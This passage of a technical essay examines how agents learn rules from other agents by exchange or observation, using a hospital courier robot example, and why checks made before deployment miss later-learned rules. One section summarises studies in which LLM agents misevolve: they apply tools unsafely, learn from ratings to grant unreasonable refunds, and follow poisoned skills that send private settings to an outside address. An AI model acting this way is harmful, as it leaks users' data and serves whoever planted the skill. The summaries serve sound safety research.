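The opposite mistake is also possible, because if the predator loses interest, the rule is credited whatever the fish did. *Towards a Model of Evolving Agents for Ambient Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, has an example with the same problem. A personal assistant learns that taking aspirin cures a cold, and it keeps the rule if the user is healthy again by a certain time. Most colds clear up anyway, so with a generous deadline the rule would pass even if aspirin did nothing.

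### A useful rule that breaks the hospital's requirement

The courier example shows how an agent that judges rules by their usefulness can keep unsafe ones. Suppose the courier is often late and asks the directory for a faster way to deliver. The second robot has an excellent score and sends two rules. Under the first, if the courier is late and carrying an item in the corridor, it moves to the isolation room. Under the second, it moves from there to the ward. Their recorded purpose is to get the item to the ward within five minutes. The courier tries the short cut three times, arrives on time each time, keeps the rules and reports that it is satisfied.

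Every step has worked as designed. But if the courier's disinfection had expired on one of those trips, the courier would have broken the hospital's one strict requirement, and the trial would still have counted as a success.

The hospital could add the requirement to the negative conditions in the record. This would help, but only after the courier had violated the requirement. If the disinfection has expired on one late trip in ten, independently of the other trips, the chance that three trial runs are all safe is 0.9³, or about 73%. The courier would then probably keep the rules. In the other 27% of cases, the hospital would discover the problem only after the courier had entered the room without being disinfected.

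The second robot sent every rule that the short cut needs, as the method requires, but it could not send the disinfection routine that makes the short cut safe.

Costantini and colleagues acknowledge that trust is especially important when an agent tries out a rule in real use. They assume that knowledge from a reliable source may be "not so good" but will not be harmful. Their earlier paper on ambient intelligence assumed that all the agents are benevolent and trusted, and noted that otherwise an agent would have to manage the risks of what it learns. The second robot is benevolent, and its rules have always worked. The assumption that knowledge from a reliable source is harmless still fails, because a rule that is safe for the sender can be dangerous for the receiver.

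In the fish example, the shoal sends the rule together with the acceptance test's conditions and deadline, and a second rule on how to evaluate the first. This is convenient if the sender is honest, since it knows what the rule is for, but a dishonest sender could set conditions that its rule is sure to meet. The receiver can avoid this by writing the conditions itself. It already knows which goal it failed to reach, although somebody would still have to tell it what else must not happen while it pursues that goal.

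The method also doesn't determine whether the new rules are consistent with the old ones. The paper leaves this to belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. That is reasonable for a paper about usefulness, but whoever builds the agent has to check both usefulness and consistency. In an example of a conflict from the ambient intelligence paper, a personal assistant has a constraint that its user must not drink alcohol while taking medicine, and the user asks about having a glass of wine. The program detects the contradiction, and its supervising layer resolves it in favour of the medicine, which the user needs to get well.

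This works because somebody wrote the constraint. No rule in P0 leads to the isolation room, but none forbids it either, so a consistency check on the courier would accept the short cut.

### Plan exchange between BDI agents

Ancona and Mascardi worked out a similar idea for BDI agents some years earlier. *Coo-BDI* (Ancona and Mascardi, 2004) describes agents that share plans, so an agent with no plan for an event can get one from another agent. *Coo-AgentSpeak*, from the same year, put this into practice for AgentSpeak agents running on the Jason interpreter, with multimedia museum guides as an application.

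The most detailed account is in *CooL-AgentSpeak*, by Mascardi, Ancona and colleagues. Each agent has a cooperation strategy with four settings:

- which agents it trusts
- whether it always looks for outside plans or does so only when it has no relevant plan of its own
- whether it uses an outside plan once and discards it, adds it to its library, or puts it in place of its own relevant plans
- how many milliseconds it waits for an answer

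The owner of a plan can also mark it as private, public or available only to named agents. When an agent needs help with an event, it suspends the event and asks its trusted agents how to handle it. They reply with suitable plans. If none arrives before the deadline, the event fails.

| | Rule exchange | Plan exchange |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | Unknown event, unreachable goal or missing computation | Always, or when it has no relevant plan |
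| Whom it asks | Agents that the directory names | Agents on its own list |
| What happens after use | Keeps, deactivates or discards the rules, depending on the result | Discards, adds or replaces, according to its policy |
| Effect on the source | Trust score can go up or down | No built-in score |

These settings affect safety. A plan is relevant if its trigger matches the event, even if its conditions are false. When a request reaches the courier in the ward, P0's first rule is relevant but can't run, so the interpreter drops the request. A courier that asks for help only when it has no relevant plan wouldn't ask here, and plan exchange would leave P0's known fault in place. With the other setting, the courier would look for outside plans for every event, including those it already handles well.

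An agent that uses a plan once and then discards it has still run a plan that nobody checked, even though its program goes back to what it was. Next time it may receive a different plan. Adding the plan to the library at least leaves a fixed text that someone can examine. Replacing existing plans with the new one is the most drastic option, because the agent gives up plans that its designers verified.

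Agents from different makers may also use different words for the same thing. In one example, a digital butler has no plan for dealing with an "invitee", while a more experienced butler has a good plan for a "guest". CooL-AgentSpeak compares the two vocabularies, gives each possible match a confidence score, and by default accepts matches above 0.9. In a later review of this work, *1000 Years of Coo-BDI* (2012), Mascardi and Ancona warn that even the best matching algorithms seldom get everything right on real vocabularies, and that a wrong match could have destructive consequences. For example, a hospital robot might treat "isolation room" and "private room" as equivalent.

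Mascardi and colleagues assume that trust is transitive. If every agent starts with only its own plans and asks only agents that it trusts, then any plan it receives comes from a trusted agent, or from one that a trusted agent trusts, and so on. This keeps the language simple, but the guarantee is weak over a long chain. If each agent is right to trust the next one 95% of the time, independently, then trust is justified at every link of a five-link chain only about 77% of the time. Mascardi and colleagues also note that Jason doesn't check beliefs for consistency, so an agent can easily end up with contradictory ones unless its programmers are very careful.

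Plan exchange does not test whether a plan helped. Mascardi and Ancona credit Costantini and colleagues with adding such a test, and suggest that similar reasoning could limit the risk from wrong matches. They write that their own system needs much more work before it is usable where safety and security are serious concerns. One direction they propose is verifying the agents that exchange plans.

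### Copying outdated rules

A rule that was safe and useful when an agent learned it can go out of date. Two papers by Costantini's group on agents that assist people discuss a result on this problem from the study of cultural evolution, which the ambient intelligence paper credits to the book *Not by Genes Alone*. Some individuals learn for themselves, while others copy, which takes less effort. In the long run a population contains both kinds, and both do only as well as the members of a population in which nobody copies.

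A small constructed model shows why. In every round, learners work out the right behaviour for current conditions. Copiers each imitate a random member of the population from the round before. With probability u, conditions change between rounds and all earlier behaviour becomes wrong. Let p be the share of copiers and q the long-run chance that a copier's behaviour is right. A copier is right if conditions haven't changed and it imitated either a learner or a copier that was right:

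```
q = (1 - u) × [(1 - p) + p × q]
```

Solving for q gives

```
q = (1 - u)(1 - p) / (1 - (1 - u)p)
```

If conditions change in one round out of ten, the results are:

| Share of copiers | Copiers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

When copiers are rare, nearly all of them imitate a learner and are at most one round out of date, but once they are common, most imitate other copiers, and an old mistake can circulate for a long time. If the right behaviour is worth 1 and learning subtracts 0.3, a learner always ends up with 0.7. Copiers average more than that until they make up about 74% of the population. At that point they also average 0.7, so the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

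Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues draw two lessons for agents in *Learning and Evolving Agents in User Monitoring and Training*. An agent can build on what it has copied and so produce new knowledge for others, or it can choose when to copy, learning for itself when that takes little effort and is accurate. They also see a benefit to the original learner that the simple model leaves out. Copiers test its rules in more situations than it could and report the results.

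That benefit depends on the reports reflecting current conditions. Suppose the hospital starts disinfecting the second robot every other day instead of before every shift. Its shortcut is now sometimes unsafe, but its trust score still reflects hundreds of good reports from before the change. The score will also be slow to fall, because the directory lowers it only after several reliable agents agree. This delay protects an honest source from a single mistaken complaint, like the one the hungry fish might send, but it also keeps an outdated rule in circulation longer.

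The ambient intelligence paper proposes that agents gain reputation by offering good rules and lose it by offering bad ones, and that those with poor reputations may become outcasts. But Costantini and colleagues concede that feedback scores are not enough for learned rules, and they also want an efficient way to check whether new knowledge fits what the agent already knows and achieves its purpose. In the user-monitoring paper, agents keep checking their learned rules and revise or withdraw them when new evidence goes against them. This is safer than accepting a rule permanently after a single trial, but it can catch a harmful rule only if the evidence includes the harm.

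### Measurements from language-model agents

The work on rule exchange contains designs, prototypes and examples, but no measurements of how often an agent accepts a harmful rule. The closest evidence comes from agents in which a large language model chooses the actions. Many of these agents save procedures that worked, as code or as written instructions, and reuse them in later tasks.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents write their own tools. In each of 25 cases, an agent first got a harmless task for which it might create a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to write files where it shouldn't. On average across eight language models, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent applied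 it unsafely, usually because it left out a security check. Even a perfect inspection of the tool would therefore have missed nearly half of the failures.

Agents did worse when taking in code from strangers. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When instructed to assess safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, still letting through nearly a third of the samples. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

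In another of their experiments, a customer service agent built up a memory of past cases over 100 simulated rounds, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The experiment resembles a trial that measures only success, because the rating worked like the `pos` condition in an acceptance record and the cost to the business did not count.

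*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), by Mao, Zhao and colleagues, studies how unsafe procedures that an agent learns in one task cause harm in a later one. The procedures are saved as "skills", which are usually text files of instructions. For example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and to save it as the standard convention. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and installs a script that sends the private settings to an outside address. Without the skill, it would have handled the request safely.

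The experiment had 25 episodes of 21 tasks. Each episode alternated blocks of malicious tasks with blocks of related harmless ones, nine of each in total, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers wiped everything between tasks except the library of skills, so later harm had to come through the library. They tested four agents, all using the same language model, with five methods of learning skills. One agent also had a method of its own, which makes 21 combinations:

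| Stage | Combinations that reached it |
|---|---|
| Wrote an unsafe skill | 21 |
| Retrieved one in the new session | 19 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 |

When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Most of the danger therefore came from an attacker who could give the agent tasks, rather than from ordinary practice. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

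Mao and colleagues also built a defence called SafeEvolve, which acts both when the agent writes a skill and when it retrieves one. At writing, one component scores the skill's risk and marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but never adds anything. At retrieval, the system weighs each skill's usefulness against its risk. If a task ends in harm, the system counts this against every skill that the agent retrieved for it, and it retires skills with too much against them. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries to preserve more of the useful steps. For comparison, the researchers ran a version with the same controls that could see only how useful the skills were. Results for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods, were:

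| Check on skills | New-session tasks with harm | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The check on usefulness is the nearest thing here to the acceptance test for logical rules. It cut harm by more than half, and the agent completed more of its work. But the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in 30.7% of the new tasks, compared with 35.3% without any check, so much of the unsafe material was still in use. SafeEvolve reduced this to 8.7%, but it also lowered completed work by 12.7 points. Each row of results covers 150 tasks, so the harm rates of 4.0% and 5.3% for the two versions of SafeEvolve represent six and eight harmful tasks, which is too small a difference to rank them on safety.

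### What carries over to logical rules

None of these percentages applies to a logic-based agent. A language model may overlook a saved skill, depart from it or refuse to follow it, which helps to explain why 21 combinations produced unsafe skills but only 15 did harm with them. A logic-based agent always carries out a learned rule if the rule is active, its trigger and conditions match, and the interpreter selects it. The interpreter can identify danger only from what someone has written into the program.

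However, a logical rule is short and has an exact meaning, so a simple program could list every rule that moves the courier into the isolation room. There is no equally reliable way to search a page of English instructions, where an unsafe step can look like a normal part of the job.

Selecting rules by their results is a weakness for logic-based agents too, because the problem doesn't depend on language models. If a rule produces a good result but includes an unsafe step, a test that checks only the result will keep the rule. The courier's short cut, which was safe for the robot that sent it, also closely resembles the sound tools that agents used unsafely.

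In both experiments, agents reuse what they learned themselves, whereas exchanging rules also spreads mistakes from one agent to another. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey 683 papers and describe unsafe material moving between agents and staying dormant across sessions. They argue that showing an update is useful doesn't amount to permission to use it more widely. Most of the work they reviewed deals with keeping unsafe material out or containing it locally, and they found little evidence on how to repair everything later derived from it.

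Withdrawing a logical rule is easy within one agent, because the record identifies exactly what to remove, but it is harder once the agent has passed the rule on. AgentSpeak plans can carry a note of which agents they came from, but not of which agents received them afterwards. The language has a message that agents can use to instruct others to delete a plan from their libraries. To recall a plan this way, every agent would have to keep a list of the agents it sent the plan to and forward the message to them. Even then, the recall could miss a plan that a recipient had rewritten.

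## Learning rules by watching another agent

The courier could also have learned the shortcut by watching the second robot at work instead of receiving its rules. Watching is useful when another agent can't or won't send its program, or when the two programs represent things so differently that the rules would make no sense to the receiver. But the courier can observe only what happened, so it has to guess from the cases it sees which conditions in the second robot's program made it act.

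### From a trace to a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a way of making this guess systematically. It is a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define an ILP task by three sets:

- B, the background knowledge, which the learner takes as given
- E+, the positive examples, which the learned rules should imply
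- E−, the negative examples, which they should not imply

The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E+
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E−
```

Cropper and Dumančić use slightly looser wording. They ask for rules that entail as many positive and as few negative examples as possible, which leaves room for errors in the data.

Suppose the courier watches the second robot on five trips. Each time the robot is in the corridor, the courier records whether it is late, whether it is carrying an item and where it goes next.

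| Trip | Late | Carrying | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | isolation room |
| 2 | no | yes | ward |
| 3 | yes | yes | isolation room |
| 4 | yes | no | depot |
| 5 | no | no | depot |

To turn this into an ILP task, let `enters(T)` mean that on trip T the robot goes from the corridor into the isolation room.

```
B:   late(t1).  late(t3).  late(t4).
     carrying(t1).  carrying(t2).  carrying(t3).
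E+:  enters(t1).  enters(t3).
E-:  enters(t2).  enters(t4).  enters(t5).
```

B has no line recording that the robot was on time on trip 2. ILP usually treats anything the program can't prove as false, which is called the closed-world assumption.

Without restrictions, there are infinitely many possible hypotheses. Designers therefore set a language bias, a limit on the form that the rules may take. Here the limit is a single rule with no conditions other than `late` and `carrying`, which leaves four candidates:

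| Conditions in the rule | Trips on which it predicts entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | wrong on 2, 4 and 5 |
| late | 1, 3, 4 | wrong on 4 |
| carrying | 1, 2, 3 | wrong on 2 |
| late, carrying | 1, 3 | fits |

Real systems can rule out some candidate rules without testing them. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called Popper that does this. When a candidate implies a negative example, Popper discards it and every more general candidate. For example, the rule with the single condition `late` fails on trip 4, so the rule with no conditions must fail there too.

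The courier ends up with this:

```
enters(T) :- late(T), carrying(T).
```

A similar task gives it a rule for going from the isolation room to the ward. Together, the rules amount to the same short cut the second robot could have sent in a message.

The learned rule, though, describes only the second robot. To use it as a plan, the courier has to go from "the robot goes through the isolation room when it is late and carrying" to "I should do that too". ILP does not justify this inference, which is sound only if the courier is in the same position as the second robot in every way that matters.

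### The condition that never varied

The search made no mistake, since the rule fits all five trips and would keep predicting the second robot's behaviour correctly. But the trips were safe because staff had disinfected that robot before its shift, which the courier's notes don't record.

Recording the disinfection would not have been enough. Suppose B also contains `disinfected(t1)` and the matching facts for the other four trips. Three possible conditions give eight candidate rules, and two of them fit the examples: the rule above, and the same rule with `disinfected(T)` added. The examples can't distinguish between these two because the robot was disinfected every time. A learner that prefers shorter rules, as ILP systems commonly do, chooses the first and so omits the condition that made the action safe.

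To keep that condition, the learner needs a sixth trip on which the robot is late, carrying and not disinfected, with `enters(t6)` as a negative example. Then only the rule with all three conditions fits. The courier needs both the new example and the record of disinfection. Without the record, trips 1 and 6 would look identical, but one would be a positive example and the other negative, so no candidate would fit. The failed search would at least alert the designers that something was missing.

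The courier could watch the second robot for years without seeing that negative example, because the robot's program doesn't check for disinfection. If staff forgot to disinfect the room one morning, the robot would go through it anyway. The courier would then record another positive example, this one without disinfection, and would have evidence that the condition didn't matter. The negative example has to come from someone who knows the hospital's requirement, or from a different robot that does check. Staff could write it by hand, since no robot has to make the trip.

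Any feature that stays the same in every observation causes this ambiguity. If a feature was true on all the trips, adding it to a rule that fits gives another rule that fits, so ten such features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules that fit equally well. Some of the features may be vital, like disinfection, and others irrelevant, like the day being a weekday. Costantini and colleagues expect this in their work on agents that assist people, and suggest using constraints and preferences to choose among the alternatives. Someone then has to write constraints that cover the danger. A simpler precaution is to start with the longest rule that fits and drop a condition only when there is a reason to. The courier might then avoid the short cut on Sundays, which would only make it slower.

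### Learning from complete states

Learning from interpretation transition is an established method with this kind of caution built in. Each example is a pair (I, J), where I is the set of facts true at one moment and J is the set true at the next. *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) defines the task as finding a program P such that T_P(I) = J for every pair, where T_P(I) is the set of conclusions obtained by applying every rule in P once to I.

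The basic algorithm begins with rules that are as specific as possible. For each fact in J, it writes a rule whose conditions describe the whole of I, including what was false. It then looks for pairs of rules like these, in which the conclusion holds at the next moment:

```
in_isolation_room :- in_corridor, late, carrying, disinfected.
in_isolation_room :- in_corridor, late, carrying, not disinfected.
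```

The two rules differ only in whether the robot is disinfected, so when the algorithm has both, it merges them and drops that condition. The courier's five trips support only the first rule, so the condition stays. If staff forget to disinfect the robot once and it takes the short cut, the algorithm also gets the second rule and drops the condition. The merged rule describes the second robot more accurately, but it is more dangerous for the courier to follow.

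The method assumes that the learner sees every relevant fact before and after each step. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) drops this assumption and lets the learner propose hidden facts to explain what it sees. Many of its tasks can't be explained without hidden facts. If the second robot was late and carrying on both days, but took the short cut on Monday and the ordinary route on Tuesday, the visible facts could not account for the difference, so the learner would look for a hidden fact. But this works only if the hidden fact affects what the teacher does. Disinfection never affects the second robot's choices, so that robot's trace has no unexplained differences that would lead the courier to suspect a hidden condition.

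Early versions of the method also handled mainly systems in which everything updates at once and each state has a single successor. *Learning any memory-less discrete semantics for dynamical systems represented by logic programs* (Ribeiro, Folschette and colleagues, 2021) extended it to other systems whose next state depends only on the present one. A BDI agent may be halfway through an intention it adopted earlier, so an observer using this method would have to see the agent's intentions as well as its surroundings.

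### Agents built to be watched

Software agents have no bodies for other agents to watch through a camera, as robots can. In *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, Costa and Botelho (2014) instead give each agent a software image, which is a description of itself that other agents can read. A fixed part lists the agent's sensors, visible attributes and possible actions. A changing part stores a snapshot of each action and the conditions under which the agent chose it, and keeps a limited history so that an apprentice agent can learn from actions taken before it started watching.

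The snapshots contain the conditions as the expert sensed them, so the apprentice doesn't have to reconstruct what the expert knew. But they include only what the designer chose to expose.

The apprentice stores each snapshot as a set of conditions paired with an action. It can use these pairs by following the order in which the expert acted or by finding recorded conditions that resemble the present ones. While watching, it compares what it would have done with what the expert did. Each match raises its confidence and each mismatch lowers it. It starts to act for itself when its confidence rises above one threshold, and goes back to watching when it falls below another.

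Costa and Botelho tested this on a virtual hand that shows the numbers one to five in sign language. The agent had to move the right fingers, and it had to reset the source of the numbers whenever the source stopped. They ran 100 simulations of 4,000 steps in each of two settings:

| | Same numbers as the experts saw | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions carried out, on average | 3,905 | 3,709 |
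| Appropriate actions | 100% | 92.95% |

With different numbers, the share of appropriate actions varied a good deal (standard deviation 7.73 percentage points) because it depended on which experts the apprentice happened to watch.

In a second test, a car too weak to drive straight up a mountain had to rock back and forth to gain speed. The apprentice reached the top on its first attempt. An agent that learned by trial and error, with a reward only at the top, needed 105 attempts. The apprentice had watched experts that already knew the best way up, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of having a good teacher.

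In these tests, the apprentices had the same sensors and actions as the experts, the snapshots contained no errors, and the experts did only the task. On a hospital floor, the second robot might stop to charge at a socket in the corridor because its battery is small, and a courier with a larger battery might copy the stop as if it were part of the delivery.

Costa and Botelho check for differences in ability. If the apprentice doesn't know what a task requires, it learns only from experts whose fixed description matches its own exactly. If the courier's description includes a record of its disinfection status and the second robot's doesn't, the courier would rightly refuse to learn from it. But if the apprentice has a list of what the task requires, the two descriptions only need to have those items in common, and someone listing the requirements for delivering a parcel could easily leave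 out disinfection. Even an exact match wouldn't distinguish two identical robots with different cleaning schedules.

The confidence score doesn't help here because it measures agreement with the expert, so the courier would become more confident each time it correctly predicted the short cut. Once it started acting, its internal check would detect only problems that stopped it from carrying out an action, and driving into the isolation room would not register as one. Costa and Botelho recognise this limitation and let outside evaluators give feedback as well. Their agent can also go back to watching after a run of unfamiliar conditions, but it counts an unfamiliar case only if the evaluation judged the action inappropriate. A courier that had never seen an undisinfected robot would therefore not go back to watching for that reason alone.

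### What nobody did and what nobody may do

Games are a good test of learning from traces because the correct rules are already written down. In *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play*, Flynn (2020) tested whether systems learn rules better by watching good players or random ones. Flynn gave three ILP systems eight complete matches of each of 36 games, including checkers and tic tac toe. In one set of matches the players moved at random, in another they used Sancho, the program that won a general game-playing contest in 2014, and a third set mixed the two equally.

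Flynn scored the learned rules by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of positive test examples and the percentage of negative ones that the rules classified correctly. Giving the same answer every time scores 50. One system, Metagol, scored 51 throughout. The results for the other two were:

| Trained on | Aleph, tested on random play | Aleph, tested on Sancho | ILASP, tested on random play | ILASP, tested on Sancho |
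|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 66 | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Sancho | 65 | 72 | 71 | 72 |
| Both | 67 | 66 | 73 | 73 |

The systems learned some games better from one kind of play, but no kind was best overall, and Flynn found no statistically significant differences in average accuracy. The systems had only 15 minutes for each task, and ILASP did worse with 16 or 24 matches than with eight because it ran out of time, so the scores are a poor guide to how well ILP could do with more computing power.

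Random matches usually ran until they reached the move limit, so the systems mistakenly learned that a game ends at the maximum move number. That rule fits nearly every random match but leaves out how a player wins. Flynn removed the task from the experiment. Aleph often memorised results instead of finding rules. In some games Sancho played every match identically (it always betrayed its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, for example), so Aleph could get a perfect score by repeating what it had seen. Similarly, the courier's rule would get a perfect score if it were tested on more of the second robot's trips.

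Neither random play nor strong play covers every situation. Random players might never reach a position in chess where they can castle, and strong players avoid positions that beginners get into all the time. The trace gives the learner no evidence about what to do in situations its teacher never met.

Flynn's experiment also had an advantage that an ordinary observer lacks. The software that ran the matches logged every legal move at every turn, so any move missing from the list was illegal and made a sound negative example. An observer sees only the moves that the players chose, and a move that nobody made may be illegal or just bad.

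The courier's negative examples are of this weaker sort. `enters(t2)` is negative because the second robot took the ordinary route when it was on time, which doesn't mean that robots on time must keep out. If the courier had recorded only the trips with a short cut, it would have had no negative examples, and the unconditional rule "always go through the isolation room" would have fitted.

The difference between what agents do and what they are allowed to do matters even more when an agent is learning norms. Costantini and colleagues give the example of a baby-sitting agent whose designers tell it that children should go to bed early. The agent watches the family to find out what "early" means, and might conclude that children aged 10 to 13 usually go to bed between 9:00 and 10:30. It can then pass this rule on to other agents. Costantini and colleagues report no test results, and if the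 children regularly stay up too late, the agent will wrongly learn to treat their usual bedtime as early.

Costantini and colleagues' advice about missing information is more useful. They recommend the unknown-world assumption, which treats a fact as neither true nor false until there is solid evidence either way. Suppose the courier's rule language includes `disinfected`, but nobody recorded it for the second robot. The closed-world assumption makes it false on all five trips, so the robot appears to have entered the room undisinfected twice. If the fact is unknown, the trips provide no evidence that entering undisinfected is acceptable.

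### How small errors grow

Even a learner that can see all the right conditions may copy imperfectly, and one mistake can lead it into a situation its teacher never faced. Suppose the courier learns the rule for entering the isolation room but not the one for leaving it, perhaps because the history it read ended too soon. P0 has no rule for delivering an item from that room, so the courier would stay there for the rest of the run.

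Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. A policy is a way of choosing an action in each situation. The task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. The learner's policy π differs from the teacher's policy π* with average probability ε per step, in the situations that the teacher meets. Then

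J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner's extra cost can be as high as 10. If it grew only in proportion to T, it would be at most 0.1.

An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and none after that. If that mistake ruins all 100 steps, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the chance of error is instead 0.1% at every step, and each error ruins the remaining steps, the expected loss is about 5.

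This is a worst case, in which the learner never recovers. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, uTε, where ε is the error in the situations that the learner itself meets and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. Otherwise u may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

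Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The learner trains on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. It then acts for itself and records the situations it gets into.
3. The teacher supplies the action that it would have taken in each of them.
4. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains again on everything, and returns to step 2.

After several rounds, the designers keep the version that does best in separate trials. The learner now has training data for the situations its own mistakes lead to. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. Engineers can also use this kind of imitation to copy an opaque controller into a form they can check.

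DAgger requires a teacher that answers questions, so it goes beyond watching, and the learner has to make mistakes to find out where they lead. DAgger also doesn't reveal hidden conditions. If the courier asked what to do when late, carrying and not disinfected, the second robot would tell it to go through the isolation room, because the second robot's program ignores disinfection.

For years, quadratic growth looked like the price of learning without a teacher to consult. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't, by counting demonstrations instead of errors per step. The argument is short in the simplest case. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the teacher's. A policy that departs from the teacher somewhere on a fraction δ of all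 runs has a probability of (1 − δ)ⁿ of matching n independent demonstrations. After n demonstrations, a policy that matches them all is therefore likely to go wrong on no more than about log|Π| / n of runs. Going wrong costs at most T, so the loss is at most about

T × log|Π| / n

which is linear in T. The learner has to use one policy throughout. If it may choose a different policy for each step, log|Π| itself grows in proportion to T, and the loss is quadratic again.

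Foster and colleagues prove this more generally for learners trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner according to how improbable it considered the teacher's action. When the teacher sometimes chooses at random, quadratic growth can still occur unless mistakes are recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't increase the learner's shortfall as a share of the possible reward. The earlier bound still holds, and an error of 0.001 per step can still produce a shortfall of 10. But under these conditions, a given number of demonstrations produces a smaller error than the older analysis assumed.

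For the courier, the same reasoning shows that with eight candidate rules and 100 independent trips, there is a 95% chance that every rule that fits all the trips will mispredict the second robot on at most ln(8/0.05)/100, or about 5%, of future trips. The dangerous rule meets this standard because it never mispredicts the robot. The costs have a similar limitation, since no step can cost more than 1. Driving into the isolation room without being disinfected would therefore count no more than the worst possible delay.

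These results apply best to choices from a short list, such as which room to enter next. Speeds and steering angles can take any value, and a learner can't expect to match them exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if disturbances naturally die away and both the teacher and the learner act smoothly and predictably. On a system they built to be difficult, sending random commands, or none, eventually worked better than any of the policies that had learned from the teacher.

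Their result is again a worst case, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment had continuous actions but did not show this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it, including demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations and policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that relies only on watching can rule out exponential growth. A courier that copied how the second robot steers round a trolley would face this problem even if it had learned perfectly which room to enter.

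## Why the first check does not cover what is learned later

The courier ends up running a program that its designers never checked, whether it receives the short cut in a message or works it out by watching. P0 keeps the courier out of the isolation room, but with the learned rules it can break the hospital's requirement in five steps: it loads an item, moves to the corridor, becomes late, loses its disinfected status and enters the room.

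Costantini, Dell'Acqua, Pereira and their co-authors have built a general argument on this problem. In *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, Costantini and colleagues conclude that designers should check a learning agent "from time to time" and not only in advance. Their reasoning, there and in later papers, has five premises:

1. The program that runs is no longer the program that the designers checked.
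2. Learning enlarges the set of events the agent recognises, so nobody can list the scenarios beforehand.
3. Events arrive in an unforeseeable order, and the number of possible orders explodes.
4. In an open system, other agents join, leave and change, so what they teach changes too.
5. Repeating the check after everything the agent learns would cost too much, if it is possible at all.

The papers differ in how much they conclude from this. *Ensuring Agent Properties under Arbitrary Sequences of Incoming Events* (Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2010) calls it "difficult or even impossible" to check an agent by static methods once it has learned new rules. But *Specification and Dynamic Verification of Agent Properties* (also by Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues) says that model checking is "by no means excluded", and in the 2024 paper Costantini recommends using static and runtime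 checks together. The argument is for adding a second kind of check, and its premises differ a good deal in how well they support it.

### A changed program

An agent that adds rules changes its program by definition. The later program, P5, may have runs that the original program, P0, lacks. A proof that P0 meets a property is therefore not by itself evidence that P5 does, even if P5 only adds a few rules to P0.

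Checking each new rule separately isn't enough, because rules that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose one robot sends the courier a rule that raises an event called `cleared` whenever a delivery is late, to tell others to make way. Another robot sends a rule that reacts to `cleared` by entering the isolation room, because staff send that robot this event after disinfecting the room. If the courier adds only one of these rules, nothing happens, because either no rule reacts to the event or nothing raises it. If it adds both, it enters the room whenever a delivery is late, whether or not anyone has disinfected the room. Renaming the words in incoming rules would not help, since event names have to match.

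### New events in unforeseeable orders

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini notes that if agents can extend their behaviour, designers may know only some of the incoming events in advance. The artificial fish, for example, had no rule for fear until another fish sent one.

But the fish could see predators all along. Its eyes didn't change when it learned to treat an existing input as an event. If an agent's sensors are fixed, a check that lets their readings vary freely covers every situation the agent can sense, even those nobody has named. The check leaves out how the agent will later respond to those readings, so this difficulty is mostly the earlier one, that the agent's program has changed. Messages are an exception because they can be any length and there is no complete list of them.

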